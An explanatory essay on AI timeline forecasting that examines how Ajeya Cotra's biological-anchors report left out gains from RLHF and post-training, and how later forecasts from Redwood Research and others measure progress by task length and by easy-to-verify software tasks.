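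Compute growth soon fell below the trend. If the trend had continued from AlphaGo Zero, the largest run would have reached about a million petaflop/s-days by the time of the GPT-3 paper. GPT-3 used 3,640, and Llama 3.1 405B, four years later, used less than half a million. *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* counted less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021. A forecaster who expected RLHF on language models as soon as a GPT-3-sized run was affordable would have been too early.

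In September 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, shared a more ambitious forecast in a post called *Draft report on AI timelines*. She estimated when developers could afford to train a "transformative" model, one that would make the economy grow ten times as fast. Her median date was about 2050. To guess how much compute the training would take, she used "biological anchors", such as the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime or all the computation in the brains of our ancestors. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) dates most of the work to between May 2019 and July 2020, when OpenAI was first applying preference training to GPT models.

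Cotra's forecast had four main parts: the compute needed in 2020, algorithmic progress, the price of compute and how much developers would spend. Fine-tuning on human feedback was not a separate part, so its benefits would have to count as algorithmic progress. Cotra wrote that she had spent the least time on that part. Her main source measured how much less compute image classifiers needed each year to match AlexNet, so it did not capture gains from training models to follow instructions.

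Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (2026) identifies this as the forecast's biggest error. Cotra's assumptions implied that effective compute (compute multiplied by how efficiently developers use it) would grow 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold, mainly because algorithms improved by about 200% a year instead of the assumed 30%. The article attributes the underestimate to the choice of AlexNet, an easy target with little room left for improvement, and doesn't discuss RLHF.

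It isn't obvious how much RLHF would have changed the estimate. A one-off 130-fold gain equals more than four years of algorithmic progress at 200% a year, or over 18 years at Cotra's 30%, but InstructGPT showed no gain on some benchmarks.

Another of Cotra's assumptions is easier to test. She told Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that a model needs more training examples as it gets larger, and that the compute each example takes depends on how long the model must act before it learns whether it succeeded. An example can be a single word for a language model predicting text, while for a model playing StarCraft it may be ten minutes of play. This "horizon length" is the main reason her three estimates based on neural networks ranged from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP. She said the evidence most likely to change her mind would be a task with a long horizon that took less, or more,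 compute to learn than she expected.

Pre-training followed by reinforcement learning has since provided some evidence. In the 30 training steps that Xiaomi charted, MiMo-V2.6-Pro learned from fewer than a million long attempts, mostly at programming tasks, although it uses 42 billion parameters for each token. If it had needed roughly one full attempt per parameter, the run would have been tens of thousands of times longer. Next-token prediction, which has a very short horizon, had already taught the model most of what it needed. The evidence is imperfect because Xiaomi's AI graders provided more information than a pass or fail, and Cotra was thinking of far more capable systems.

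Cotra took human feedback seriously in her other work. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (March 2021), she called for more research on aligning existing large models. *Without specific countermeasures* later described training one model with human feedback on many tasks as the most straightforward route to transformative AI. But her forecast had no way to express the benefit of human feedback in compute. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues still found that forecasters had paid little attention to improvements made after pre-training.

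More recent forecasters focus much more on the effects of post-training. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, noted that GPT-5 probably didn't have a substantially better pre-trained model than its predecessors. It took this as some evidence that OpenAI expected smaller returns from more pre-training than from more reinforcement learning. Redwood based its forecast on the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. If that length doubled every 170 days, models would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years. This approach includes the effects of post-training without converting them into compute, but the results depend on which tasks the forecaster chooses.

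Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) compared software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy to verify with the broader set used by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. The tasks that models could complete half the time were about 20 times longer in the easily verified class, compared with a forecast of about 4 times. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks would be expected to help most on such tasks. Redwood also describes overall progress in terms of effective compute or the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Either measure can rise steadily while the gap between checkable and uncheckable work widens.
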